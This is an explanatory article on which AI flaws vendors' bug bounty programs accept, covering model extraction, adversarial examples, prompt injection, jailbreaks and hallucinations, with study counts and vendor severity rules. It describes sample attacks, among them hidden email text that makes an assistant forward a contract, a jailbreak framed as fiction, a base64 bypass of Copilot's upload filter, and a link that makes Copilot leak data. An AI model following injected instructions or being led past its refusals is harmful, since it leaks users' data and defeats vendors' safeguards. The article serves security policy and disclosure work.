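# Which AI flaws bug bounty programs pay for: model extraction, adversarial examples, prompt injection and jailbreaking

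## What is a bug bounty, and which AI flaws are in question?

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by a company, the vendor, to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in its products. Google has run one for its web services since November 2010. HackerOne (2025), which hosts programs for other companies, counted $81 million in payments over one year. A vulnerability disclosure program also gives outsiders a channel and rules for reporting flaws, but promises no money.

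Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 40% ran a bug bounty, about 16% ran a disclosure program without payment, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Most therefore leave open whether someone who makes a chatbot misbehave has found a security flaw, a question that older software seldom raised.

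### One report, from discovery to payment

An ordinary web flaw shows how bug bounties work. *Leaking the email of any YouTube user for $10,000* (2025) is the pseudonymous researcher brutecat's own account of it.

YouTube shows viewers a channel's name but not the Google account behind it. The researcher noticed that opening the small menu beside a live-chat message made YouTube's server send back a hidden identifier for the commenter's Google account. Putting a different channel into the request returned that channel's identifier, even if its owner had never chatted. The researcher and a friend then searched neglected Google products for one that would convert the identifier into an email address. They found that the sharing function in Pixel Recorder, a service for voice recordings, did this. Sharing a recording also emailed a notice to the victim, but the notice stopped going out when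 the pair gave their recording a title 2.5 million characters long.

The researcher sent the report to Google on September 15, 2024. Triage, the vendor's first review of whether a report is valid, new and covered by the rules, took a day. On October 3 Google's reward panel marked the report as a duplicate of a bug Google was already tracking, and Google patched the YouTube half. The researcher replied the same day that the panel had overlooked the Pixel Recorder half, and supplied a way around the patch. In November the panel awarded $3,133, rating the likelihood of exploitation "medium". The product team sent the report back for another review, and in December the panel raised the likelihood to "high" and added $7,500, after one deduction for the complexity of the attack. By February 9, 2025, 147 days after the report, Google had fixed both halves. The researcher published three days later.

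In that case, the payment came before the fix, and the total more than tripled after the flaw was reassessed. Vendors set bounties in different ways. Google's general rules, in a copy from February 2025, set amounts by type of flaw and sensitivity of the service: $101,010 for running one's own code on its most sensitive servers, and $13,337 for a flaw in an ordinary Google service that exposes a user's saved address. The panel could raise the amount by half for an exceptional report, halve it for a poor one, or lower it if the attack needed a lot of help from the victim. Employees at the software company GitLab calculate a score with CVSS, a public formula that rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, according to the staff handbook page *HackerOne Process*.

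A program's scope is the set of products and types of flaw that its rules cover. A report on anything else is out of scope and normally earns nothing. Duplicate reports normally earn nothing either, because most vendors, including Google, pay only the first person to report a flaw. Safe harbor is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

A report's outcome also affects the researcher's reputation. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved report adds seven points. An "informative" report, which is accurate but requires no action from the vendor, adds none. A report without a reproducible problem or a demonstrated effect on security is "not applicable" and subtracts five points.

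Triage has come under strain since AI tools began producing reports in bulk. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than the year before, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Software agents now process close to half of HackerOne's reports and close the clear-cut ones, and researchers must prove their identity before submitting to a bounty program. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its open-source program until the end of the year because most of the automated submissions were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Vendors that receive many invalid reports have good reason to prefer flaws they can confirm quickly.

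### What counts as a security flaw

Security engineers traditionally sort the damage by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read a piece of information, and the YouTube flaw violated it. Integrity means that nobody can change data without permission, so a thief who alters the bank details on someone else's invoice violates it. Availability means that a service works when people need it, and an attacker can violate it by flooding a mail server until it stops responding.

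A flaw has security impact if it breaches one of these and harms someone other than the person who causes the breach. The second condition rarely excludes ordinary web flaws, which nearly always have a victim. It matters a great deal for AI flaws, because many people who make a model misbehave are the only ones who see the result.

### The AI flaws

Take an email assistant: a language model with access to someone's mailbox, able to summarize messages, flag suspicious ones, and draft and send replies.

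Model extraction, or model stealing, means recovering a model from its answers to queries. A competitor might send the assistant a huge number of messages, record the replies, and use them to work out the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour), its architecture, or enough of its behaviour to build an imitation. Copying the weights from a badly configured storage server is a more familiar kind of theft, which Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) classifies as ordinary information disclosure.

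An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. For example, a fraudster might change a few characters in a phishing email so that an AI assistant marks it as safe, though a human reader sees no difference. A filter that misses some ordinary phishing emails is inaccurate, but those emails are not adversarial examples.

Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a web page, email or file. For example, a stranger might send the user an email containing white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwards the contract. Microsoft counts injected text as a vulnerability only if it substantially changes what the model does.

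A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce content its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, an assistant might refuse to write a fake bank notice for stealing passwords, but write one when the user presents the request as a scene from a novel. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Jailbreaks overlap with direct prompt injections, since the user types both, and people often use the terms loosely. The difference is that an injection makes the model follow instructions it should have ignored, rather than getting it past a refusal.

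Harmful outputs are dangerous, offensive or otherwise damaging content, such as a slur in a draft reply, whether or not anyone attacked the model to get it. A hallucination is a false statement or invented name that a model presents as fact, such as a Thursday meeting that appears in an email summary but not in any of the emails. Vendors tend to call both "content issues", meaning bad output that has no security impact.

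Extraction, adversarial examples, prompt injection and jailbreaks are upstream flaws, technical weaknesses in a model or the system around it. Harmful outputs and hallucinations matter because of downstream harm, the damage that outputs do to people, such as a user who travels across town for a meeting the model invented. A jailbreak that produces a fake bank notice is an upstream flaw even if its finder deletes the notice and no one is harmed. Sending the notice to a thousand strangers causes downstream harm as well, even before anyone breaks into their accounts.

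The three traditional headings do not fully cover these flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, lists model extraction as a privacy compromise and adversarial examples, under the name "evasion", as an integrity violation. It lists prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, and also under misuse, which is not one of the traditional three. The taxonomy does not cover inaccuracy caused by a design fault with no attacker involved.

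### Why language models fit the rules badly

A language model writes a reply by calculating how probable each possible next word is, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal now and a fake bank notice a minute later. Suppose the white-on-white instruction makes the assistant leak the contract one time in five. A triager who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and may close the report as not reproducible. Ten tries reduce the chance of missing the flaw to about 11%, but take more time. The randomness hardly hinders an attacker, who could send a thousand emails to a thousand assistants and still get about two hundred contracts. Even so, the early AI criteria tend to favor repeatable failures. Google's, from October 2023, describe adversarial perturbation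 as producing a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output".

AI flaws can also be harder to repair. Google could close the YouTube leak by changing the code that sent out the identifier. Piao and colleagues note that the rules in an AI system are probabilistic and come from vast quantities of data, so there is often no single line of code to fix. Nobody wrote an instruction telling the assistant to trust white text, for example. The developer can train the model further or put a filter in front of it, but a reworded attack may get past either one. Sometimes it is easier to change the software around the model. If the user had to approve every outgoing message, the assistant could not send the contract without the user seeing it.

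This also makes the rule on duplicates harder to apply. HackerOne lets a vendor treat several reports as one if a single fix resolves them all. When no single fix exists, it is hard to say whether two differently worded jailbreaks are one bug or two.

Whether AI flaws need their own rules is an open question. Piao and colleagues describe the view that they do, because the attacks exploit learned rules and generative abilities that older threat models did not consider. On the rival view, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database query or a prompt. That easily settles the case of the stolen contract, but it helps much less with jailbreaks, where a safeguard fails without leaking anyone's data.

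### From the 2018 question to the 2023 criteria

People raised these problems before chatbots were common. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) included a short appendix entry on "AI-specific exploit bounties" in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether existing bounties were likely to extend to AI, whether AI vendors should offer them, and whether governments, charities or other third parties might pay where vendors would not, for instance for flaws in open-source machine learning frameworks. They left these questions open, along with the previous entry's question of what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system.

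Vendors were slow to write rules on AI flaws. The earliest change that Piao and colleagues found in archived policies came in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. Updates stayed rare until 2023, when seven of the companies in their sample revised their rules on AI. That August, Microsoft published its severity classification, and in October Google published a table of attacks with a verdict on each.

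| Flaw | Google: in scope | Google: out of scope | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hidden from the victim and changes the victim's account or assets; or feeds decisions that directly affect victims | Misleading or forbidden content in one's own session | In scope if it substantially changes the model's behaviour and can affect other users |
| Adversarial example | Reliably fools a security control in a way an attacker can exploit | No convincing attack or path to harm | In scope if altered inputs consistently cause errors with security impact |
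| Model extraction | Exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copy, or a model that is not confidential | Depends on the attacker's accuracy and the sensitivity of the data |
| Jailbreak or hallucination | None in one's own session | All in one's own session | Out of scope if only the attacker sees the response |

Both companies were in effect asking whether a flaw had a victim other than the person exploiting it, as the YouTube flaw did. Neither treated the excluded cases as trivial. Google pointed to a separate channel for content issues, and Microsoft encouraged researchers to send such findings through product feedback, as they would any bug without security consequences. In October 2025 Google launched a separate reward program for AI flaws. SecurityWeek reported that its top standard reward was $20,000, for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in Google's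 flagship products.

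## Which AI flaws do vendors accept, and which do they refuse?

Vendors that mention AI in their rules usually accept model extraction and most prompt injections, and usually refuse jailbreaks and hallucinations. The main evidence is the study by Piao, Li and Woods, and its January 2026 version covers rules up to August 2025. The overall pattern is fairly reliable, but the individual percentages are much less so because each comes from a handful of policies.

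### How the study worked

Many companies call themselves AI companies for marketing reasons, so the researchers needed a list that someone else had checked. They took vendors from nine product categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm whose customers consult its lists when buying software. The categories include model providers, code assistants, chatbot platforms and data science tools. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 264 vendors.

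They then looked for each vendor's policy on security reports. They searched security.txt files (a standard place for a website to list its security contact), the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and the wider web, and checked the results against each company's own site. They found policies for 168 vendors and found no reporting channel for the other 96, two of which may have gone out of business. Forty-eight policies mentioned AI flaws, which is 18% of all the vendors, or 29% of those with a policy.

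From the 48 policies the researchers took 422 passages about AI, each containing one idea, and sorted them with a codebook, a fixed list of labels such as "excluded vulnerability categories" or "separate pricing". Choosing a label takes judgment. To check that different people would choose the same ones, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 passages picked at random. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would get by luck:

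κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The labellers scored 0.816. If chance alone would have produced 20% agreement, for example, that score means they agreed on about 85% of the passages. After settling their differences, they revised the codebook, and one of them labelled the remaining passages alone. The score is good evidence that the labelling was consistent, but not that the categories were right, and at least one was wrong.

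### The counts

The researchers then recorded every AI flaw that a policy named and whether the vendor put it in or out of scope. The first four columns below come from their counts. The last column gives a 95% interval calculated from those counts, to show how uncertain results from such small numbers are.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% | 60–98% |
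| Adversarial example | 4 | 1 | 80% | 38–96% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% | 45–88% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% | 27–65% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% | 10–57% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% | 3–51% |

Jailbreaking is usually out of scope, so vendors don't pay for jailbreak reports unless they have specifically asked for them. Anthropic, for instance, runs a program for universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, the filters it places around its models.

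Each of these flaws appears in few policies. In a sample of 264 vendors, only ten entries mention model extraction, so almost every vendor left it out. "Vendors accept model extraction" therefore means only that nine of those ten entries put it in scope.

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the textbook one when samples are small. With *p* for the share in scope, *n* for the number of entries and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

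centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

For model extraction, *p* is 0.9 and *n* is 10. The centre is 1.092 / 1.384 = 0.789 and the half-width is 0.193, so the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. For adversarial examples, *p* is 0.8 and *n* is 5. The centre is 0.670 and the half-width is 0.294, so the interval runs from about 38% to 96%. With only five entries, we can't tell whether most vendors refuse adversarial examples or nearly all accept them.

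The formula assumes that the entries are a random sample from a larger group of similar vendors. That is not quite true, because Gartner's lists favor established products and the researchers tried to collect every policy on them. A reader who only cares about these particular vendors in 2025 can ignore the intervals. Even then, if one vendor had reversed its position on adversarial examples, the figure would have dropped from 80% to 60%.

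The gap between model extraction and jailbreaking holds despite these limitations, because their intervals do not overlap. The order of the top three flaws is not reliable, as the data do not show that vendors are more willing to accept model extraction than adversarial examples or prompt injection.

### What the categories hide

The same flaw can fit several categories. If hidden text makes an email assistant forward a contract, one vendor might classify this in its rules as unauthorized data access, which was in scope in 9 of 9 entries. Another might call it prompt injection (10 of 14), information disclosure (7 of 9) or data leakage (4 of 6). Some of the difference between these figures may come from vendors' wording rather than from how they would handle the report.

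Piao and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they divided the flaws into three groups: breaches of ordinary system security, such as access controls; attacks on the model, such as extraction and jailbreaking; and bad behaviour by AI features, such as hallucination. Adding up the rows in their table gives 29 of 32 in scope for the first group, 40 of 58 for the second and 25 of 50 for the third. Vendors are most willing to accept an AI flaw when they describe it by the security rule it breaks, as they do with ordinary software flaws.

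The row for "harmful or insecure output" is the least useful because it combines two problems. Priceline, the travel site, defines harmful output as "harmful, inappropriate, or misleading responses", which is a content issue. Glean, which sells workplace search software, lists "insecure output handling" as in scope. Security engineers use that phrase for software that uses a model's output without checking it properly. If a chatbot's reply contains code and the website runs it in the reader's browser, an attacker may be able to take over the reader's account, even if nothing in the reply is offensive. A vendor could easily accept reports of the second problem and refuse reports of the first. The 45% in the table is therefore probably higher than the share of vendors that accept reports of offensive or dangerous content.

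The study also reports inconsistent percentages for this row and for hallucination. The introduction gives 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, while the results section gives 42% and 14%. The counts in the table match 45% (10 of 22) and 14% (1 of 7). The 17% would fit 1 in 6, so one version may have used an older count. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but it is safer to quote the percentages with their counts.

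Labeling a flaw as simply accepted or refused also leaves out the conditions. Google accepts a prompt injection that changes a victim's account but refuses one that affects only the attacker's own session, so neither label fits. Asana, which makes work management software, considers prompt injection reports if the researcher can cause "a measurable security impact to Asana, not just manipulating the AI model". The study counts that as acceptance, although many injections would not meet the condition.

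These counts cover only written rules, so they do not show how many reports of each kind vendors received or how they triaged them. Ten of the vendors also ran private programs, whose scope only invited researchers can read. Vendors' actual decisions on reports would be a much better test, but vendors rarely publish the reports they reject.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues also sorted all 264 vendors by their general position on AI reports. They describe 46 as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive.

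The proactive vendors give researchers some information about AI flaws, but the amount varies widely. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, encourage reports of such flaws. They tend to define the flaws or give examples, and several have a separate program or severity scale for them. The travel search company Skyscanner supplied a sample query for testing its AI for bias. These vendors also refuse many flaws, but they often allow exceptions. Priceline reviews AI reports case by case and pays for problems that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way".

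Another 29 proactive vendors, among them Amazon, Apple, Adobe, GitLab and Nvidia, added AI to their existing rules. Twenty-one listed the AI products they cover, and 12 listed types of flaw, usually without explaining them. Four used terms as broad as "model safety issues", which could mean anything from stolen model weights to offensive output. Only two of the 29 offered a guide to testing AI.

The remaining eight companies accepted AI reports but did not pay for them, including OpenAI, Dropbox, GitHub, the design service Canva and the model developer Cohere. They directed researchers to an online form, a button in the product or an email address outside the bounty program. Counting these companies as "proactive" is generous, since they paid no more for AI reports than companies that refused them outright.

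Silent vendors, such as Cursor, Huawei, Intel, Samsung and Zoom, have a policy that does not mention AI. Sixty-six publish the policy themselves and 49 host it on a bounty platform. Silent vendors may still act on reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, though its policy did not cover AI. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI flaws to the categories on their report forms, using a well-known top ten list from the security nonprofit OWASP, so a researcher can file a report under "prompt injection" even if the vendor has never said whether it wants such reports.

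The "restrictive" label is misleading because 96 of the 103 vendors in that group have no channel for security reports of any kind, so they have not taken a position on AI. The other seven, under 3% of the sample, expressly refuse AI reports. They include Tripadvisor and the Greek shopping site Skroutz, which excludes its chatbot. The Brazilian bank Nubank describes its exclusion of applications built on language models as temporary.

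The seven vendors that refuse and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53 that mention AI, but the study's headline figure is 48. Some of the seven exclude an AI product without naming any flaw, which might explain the difference.

Vendors' handling of AI flaws varies widely by line of business. About 48% of model providers mentioned AI flaws, against 17% of other vendors. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. Model providers also account for more than half of the entries in each of the three groups of flaws, so the table of counts mostly describes companies that build models and is less informative about the many companies that build products on top of them. One reason for the gap, Piao and colleagues suggest, is that a company that rents its model from someone else may be unable to fix a flaw in it.

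### How the rules changed from 2018 to 2025

The researchers traced changes to the 48 policies through the Internet Archive and the change logs on bounty platforms. They found 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors. About 38% added products or flaws to a program's scope, and 19% excluded them. Most of the others concerned rewards, testing rules and similar details.

That makes additions twice as common as exclusions, but the method is biased toward additions because the researchers looked only at the history of vendors that still mentioned AI in 2025. A company that accepted AI flaws in 2023 and deleted the whole passage a year later would not be in the data.

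Few vendors changed their policies on AI flaws in the four years after Tripadvisor's exclusion in 2018. The search company Coveo mentioned AI in 2021, and Dropbox and the messaging company Sendbird did so in 2022. Changes became common in 2023. At least 20 companies made them in 2024, and more than 15 did in the first eight months of 2025. Some changes made vendors more welcoming, but in 2023 four vendors formally excluded certain reports, such as those about getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions or go off topic. Microsoft made the most changes, mainly to how it calculates rewards.

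Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Some vendors may have accepted them earlier under general rules about stolen data, but the study could not detect this.

Piao and colleagues probably misdate Asana's note on prompt injection, which they place in June 2020 in one passage and March 2020 in another. Willison (2022) coined the term more than two years later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post of September 12, 2022, about examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. In one of them, a model that was supposed to translate a sentence into French followed the instructions in the sentence instead. According to *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), Jon Cefalu had privately reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022, but even that was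 about two years after the dates given for Asana's note.

Copies of Asana's rules from 2025 contain the note without a date. Perhaps the policy page dates from 2020 and Asana added the note later. The mistake, if it is one, matters because Piao and colleagues cite the note as evidence that vendors reacted faster to prompt injection than to model extraction. They would reach the same conclusion without it, because Microsoft's criteria covered prompt injection by August 2023, 11 months after Willison's post, whereas model extraction took seven years.

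### What has changed since

Several vendors in the study have changed their programs since it ended in August 2025, OpenAI most of all. At the time, OpenAI considered false and harmful output "strictly out of scope" and directed reports about its models to a separate form. On March 25, 2026, it opened a second bounty program for safety problems that do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026).

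OpenAI's new program covers prompt injections in which an outsider's text takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. The program also covers replies that reveal OpenAI's confidential information about how its models reason, and ways of evading account bans. OpenAI considers other flaws individually if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, and OpenAI will not pay for results such as rude language or easily searchable information. It makes exceptions in private programs on particular dangers, including one for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards.

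The new rules show how quickly these percentages go out of date. If the study counted OpenAI among the vendors refusing prompt injection, the share accepting it would rise from 10 of 14 to 11 of 14, or 79%. If the study did not include OpenAI in that row, the share would be 11 of 15, or 73%. The jailbreaking figure would not change, at least for the public program. In November 2026, OpenAI also raised the rewards in its older security program, to a maximum of $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

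Other vendors have changed their programs in different ways. Google launched a separate program for AI flaws in October 2025, too late for the study to include. An undated Adobe announcement describes updated rules for testing prompt injection and data leaks through AI output, with plans to extend them from web applications to mobile and desktop products. GitHub reorganized its bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026) described in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Intel has suspended its bounty altogether, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop*. Intel has not given a reason, but outside experts suspect that AI-generated reports are the cause there too. The 2025 counts are therefore out of date for several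 of these companies.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count. The closest work is *FLARE-AI*, a survey by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It covers forms from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, government agencies and nonprofit databases. They recorded whether each system takes vulnerabilities, incidents or hazards. These categories are much broader than those in the table above, so their results cannot update it. They found that Google defines four types of prompt attack and accepts three in its bounty program, sending content violations elsewhere. At OpenAI, more than one reporting route could cover the same problem. They often could not tell what was in scope, even after reading the documentation carefully. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

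*AI and LLM Security Testing for Bug Bounties*, a guide for bounty hunters, reports a larger number, with AI features in scope at more than 1,100 HackerOne programs, up 270% in a year. The guide is a weak source for this statistic, but growth on that scale would fit the rush of rule changes in 2024 and 2025. Even if accurate, the figures don't show which flaws those programs accept, because a company can put its chatbot in scope and still refuse every jailbreak.

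## What reasons do vendors give for drawing the line where they do?

Many vendors that refuse AI flaws only list them. Others explain themselves, and Piao and colleagues sorted the explanations into five main reasons.

| Reason for refusing | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable security impact | 8 | Asana: "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected model behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner: "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
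| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta: "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub: "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off" |
| Cannot be patched | 2 | OpenAI: "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" |

One vendor can give several reasons, so the counts don't sum to the number of vendors. They also cover only the reasons vendors wrote in their policies, which may differ from the reasons they use to decide on an individual report.

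### What a program has to settle before it pays

Bounty program staff have to decide whether a reported flaw is real, whether someone has already reported it, how serious it is, and what would count as fixing it. Even the YouTube leak led to disagreements about duplicates and severity. But a triager could at least send the same request, get the same identifier back, and check after the repair that the request no longer returned it. The repair matters to the vendor because, once it has accepted a report, it can't plead ignorance if criminals exploit the flaw, and fixing the flaw ends that liability.

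AI flaws make all of this harder, and Google was unusually frank about the difficulties in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (December 2024). In the first year of rewards for generative AI flaws, Google received more than 140 reports. About one in six led a product team to change something, close to the rate across Google's other programs, so the difficulties did not make AI reports noticeably less useful than ordinary ones.

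Google also has difficulty telling duplicates apart, which is not among the five reasons. Suppose one researcher gets a forbidden answer by asking for a scene from a novel, and another gets it by asking for a film script. If Google pays both, a third can seek payment for trying a stage play. If Google treats all three as one flaw, the later two researchers have no reason to report anything, even if their versions still work after Google has dealt with the novel version. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that by late 2026 the company was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports of all kinds as in 2023.

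### Too little impact

Vendors most often cite a lack of security impact, which is also the easiest reason to defend. A vendor pays bounties to make its customers safer, and an attack that affects only the attacker does not endanger those customers. Piao and colleagues found that Amazon gives this reason for hallucinations, in which it sees "no clear application security impact" to verify.

Vendors and researchers often disagree about what demonstrates impact. In January 2026, Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* summarized a dispute, first covered by BleepingComputer, over several flaws a researcher found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. For example, the researcher got around Copilot's block on uploading certain file types by encoding the files in base64, a standard way of writing any file as plain text. Microsoft ruled the reports out of scope. It can do so if, for example,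 an attack crosses no security boundary or affects only the finder's own environment.

Microsoft's test is a sensible condition for payment, because there may be nothing valuable behind a bypassed filter. But an outside researcher usually can't see what is behind the filter, which Microsoft can. If the researcher has to prove the next step alone, Microsoft will reject some flaws that its own engineers could easily have confirmed.

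The security-impact criterion also excludes some serious harms. If someone gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, no data leaks and nobody else is in the conversation, but people outside it could be harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some universal jailbreaks of this kind, so they evidently don't require a victim in the session.

A vendor that calls a flaw "low risk" is making a different claim, because it admits the flaw exists and chooses to accept it. The email assistant illustrates GitHub's "security/usability trade-off". Asking the user to approve every action would stop many attacks but make the assistant tedious to use.

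A program needs a severity scale to judge risk consistently. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI flaws until October 2025, Google rated impact and probability separately as high, medium or low. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss and the number of users at risk. Probability was lower if, for instance, the attacker first needed access to the victim's device. A report that scored low on both earned public credit but no money.

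Google also excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, such as getting the answer to a dangerous question when it was already online. This is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing when a model can combine scattered facts into a plan and then help when a step goes wrong. A vendor that relies on this reason has to compare its model with other tools again each time the model improves.

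### Expected behaviour

Seven vendors refuse some reports because the reported behavior is normal for a model. This reasoning comes from ordinary software, where a bug is a departure from the design. A language model generates probable words and has no built-in step that checks whether they are true, so a model that invents a hotel is not departing from its design in the same sense as a server that sends out the wrong identifier.

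But "expected" can mean either predicted or intended. Skyscanner can predict that a model will occasionally invent a hotel, but surely doesn't intend it to. Software companies also predict that their next release will contain security flaws, and they pay for reports of those. Calling the behavior expected is an even weaker reason for excluding jailbreaks, because they defeat the developer's efforts to train the model to refuse. The reason is strongest when the model has done what the user asked, such as writing a rude poem.

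Piao and colleagues compare AI vendors with makers of spell-checkers, whom nobody expects to stop their products from correcting the grammar of abusive messages. If the comparison holds, the main thing new about AI is that people expect vendors to prevent more harm. The comparison is limited, because a spell-checker does not write the abusive message, and its maker never advertised that it would refuse to help with one.

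The title of their study includes the phrase "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", which they cite as an example of the reasoning vendors use to exclude content problems. In Google's rules, however, the phrase helps explain why Google pays for reports of abuse risks. Google reasons that it often shouldn't switch off a feature that people can misuse, and should protect it instead. Google would therefore reward a technique for getting masses of fake reviews past the defenses of Google Maps, but not a report that one particular business seemed to have fake ratings.

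The same distinction would work for AI. A program could pay for a new method that reliably defeats a model's refusals, but not for individual bad answers. Vendors can reasonably decline to pay for each example of a flaw because it is "inherent to the product", but that is a poor reason to exclude the whole class.

### Flaws that do not repeat

A triager who can't reproduce a flaw can't confirm it, show it to engineers or check the repair. Google found that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough to reproduce a flaw. Closely related models respond differently, and a flaw can disappear and reappear as Google adjusts a model. When an attempt fails, the triager doesn't know whether the report is wrong, the test is wrong, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred tries.

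The last possibility is expensive to rule out by hand. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A triager needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed if it works once in a hundred tries. If the attack works half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance. OpenAI's safety program requires attacks to work at least half the time, which saves its triagers a lot of work.

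Rarer failures can still be harmful. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement far too high because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. This objection is strong for dangerous information, which a user can't be made to forget, and for any attack that is easy to repeat. The post also quotes an exception in OpenAI's rules for high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke.

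A script can send the same prompt 300 times, so a program could ask for a measured success rate instead of a reliable demonstration. A 2% success rate over 1,000 tries is better evidence than one screenshot. Changes to the model are harder to handle because the researcher may not know which version answered. The vendor is more likely to have a record of the version, and Google said it would look for ways to collect the necessary data without invading users' privacy.

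Poor reproducibility is therefore a fair reason to reject a particular report, but not to exclude a whole class of flaws, since some jailbreaks work nearly every time and some prompt injections rarely work.

### Flaws without a patch

Only two vendors mentioned the lack of a patch, but this reason most clearly separates AI from older software. According to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI argued in 2025 that problems with its models usually needed "significant research and a broader approach". *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes OpenAI's later safety program, which still excludes forbidden content as "not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google similarly suggested that any model might have an infinite number of jailbreaks.

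People who run bounty programs worry about an open-ended bill. If a company pays for one wording of an attack but can't block the next, it pays for reports of the same problem repeatedly, and each report leaves it with a known weakness it can't remove.

Yet prompt injection has no complete fix either, and it was in scope in 10 of the 14 entries in the study. Microsoft's response to a 2026 attack on its 365 Copilot helps explain why. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that one click on a crafted link could make Copilot search a victim's data and send it out, according to РБК-Україна's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам*. Microsoft closed the route the data took. The model still couldn't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from commands hidden in other text, so outside experts expected attackers to find new routes.

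Microsoft could fix the software around the model but not the model itself. Such a fix is often possible for prompt injection because the harm happens in a later step, such as sending an email or loading an image from an attacker's server, and engineers can block that step. When a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, the text itself is harmful, and a filter has to classify the text by its meaning to stop it.

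Companies can't rule out every future memory error in a large ordinary program either, though the problem is milder there, and they still pay people who find one. "Cannot be patched" makes more sense if it means that engineers can't change anything specific in response to a particular report. This reading fits the line vendors draw between prompt injections and jailbreaks fairly well, but it doesn't explain why they refuse to pay for injections that change only a model's words.

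### How Microsoft rates an AI flaw

Microsoft has turned several of these judgments into a procedure. Its severity classification for AI systems first separates attacks that work through the model from those that don't. If someone edits the weights directly after training, for instance, the triager uses Microsoft's ordinary definition of tampering.

The remaining flaws fall into three categories, which determine what the triager looks at next. "Inference manipulation" changes a model's response to a request without changing the model, and covers prompt injection and adversarial examples. "Model manipulation" interferes with training, for instance by adding poisoned records to the data. "Inferential information disclosure" means working out secret information from a model's answers.

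| What the attacker does | What the triager looks at | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Injects instructions or alters an input | Takes another user's data or acts with their privileges, with no action by the victim | Critical |
| | The same, but the victim must do something, such as click | Important |
| | Only influences the output | Content-related issue |
| Poisons the model or its training data | Output affects decisions about other users or is shown to them | Critical |
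| | Output affects or reaches only the attacker | Low |
| Infers the model's architecture or weights | Confidential / general / public | Critical / Important / Low |
| Reconstructs training records or infers sensitive details in them | Confidential / general / public | Important / Moderate / Low |
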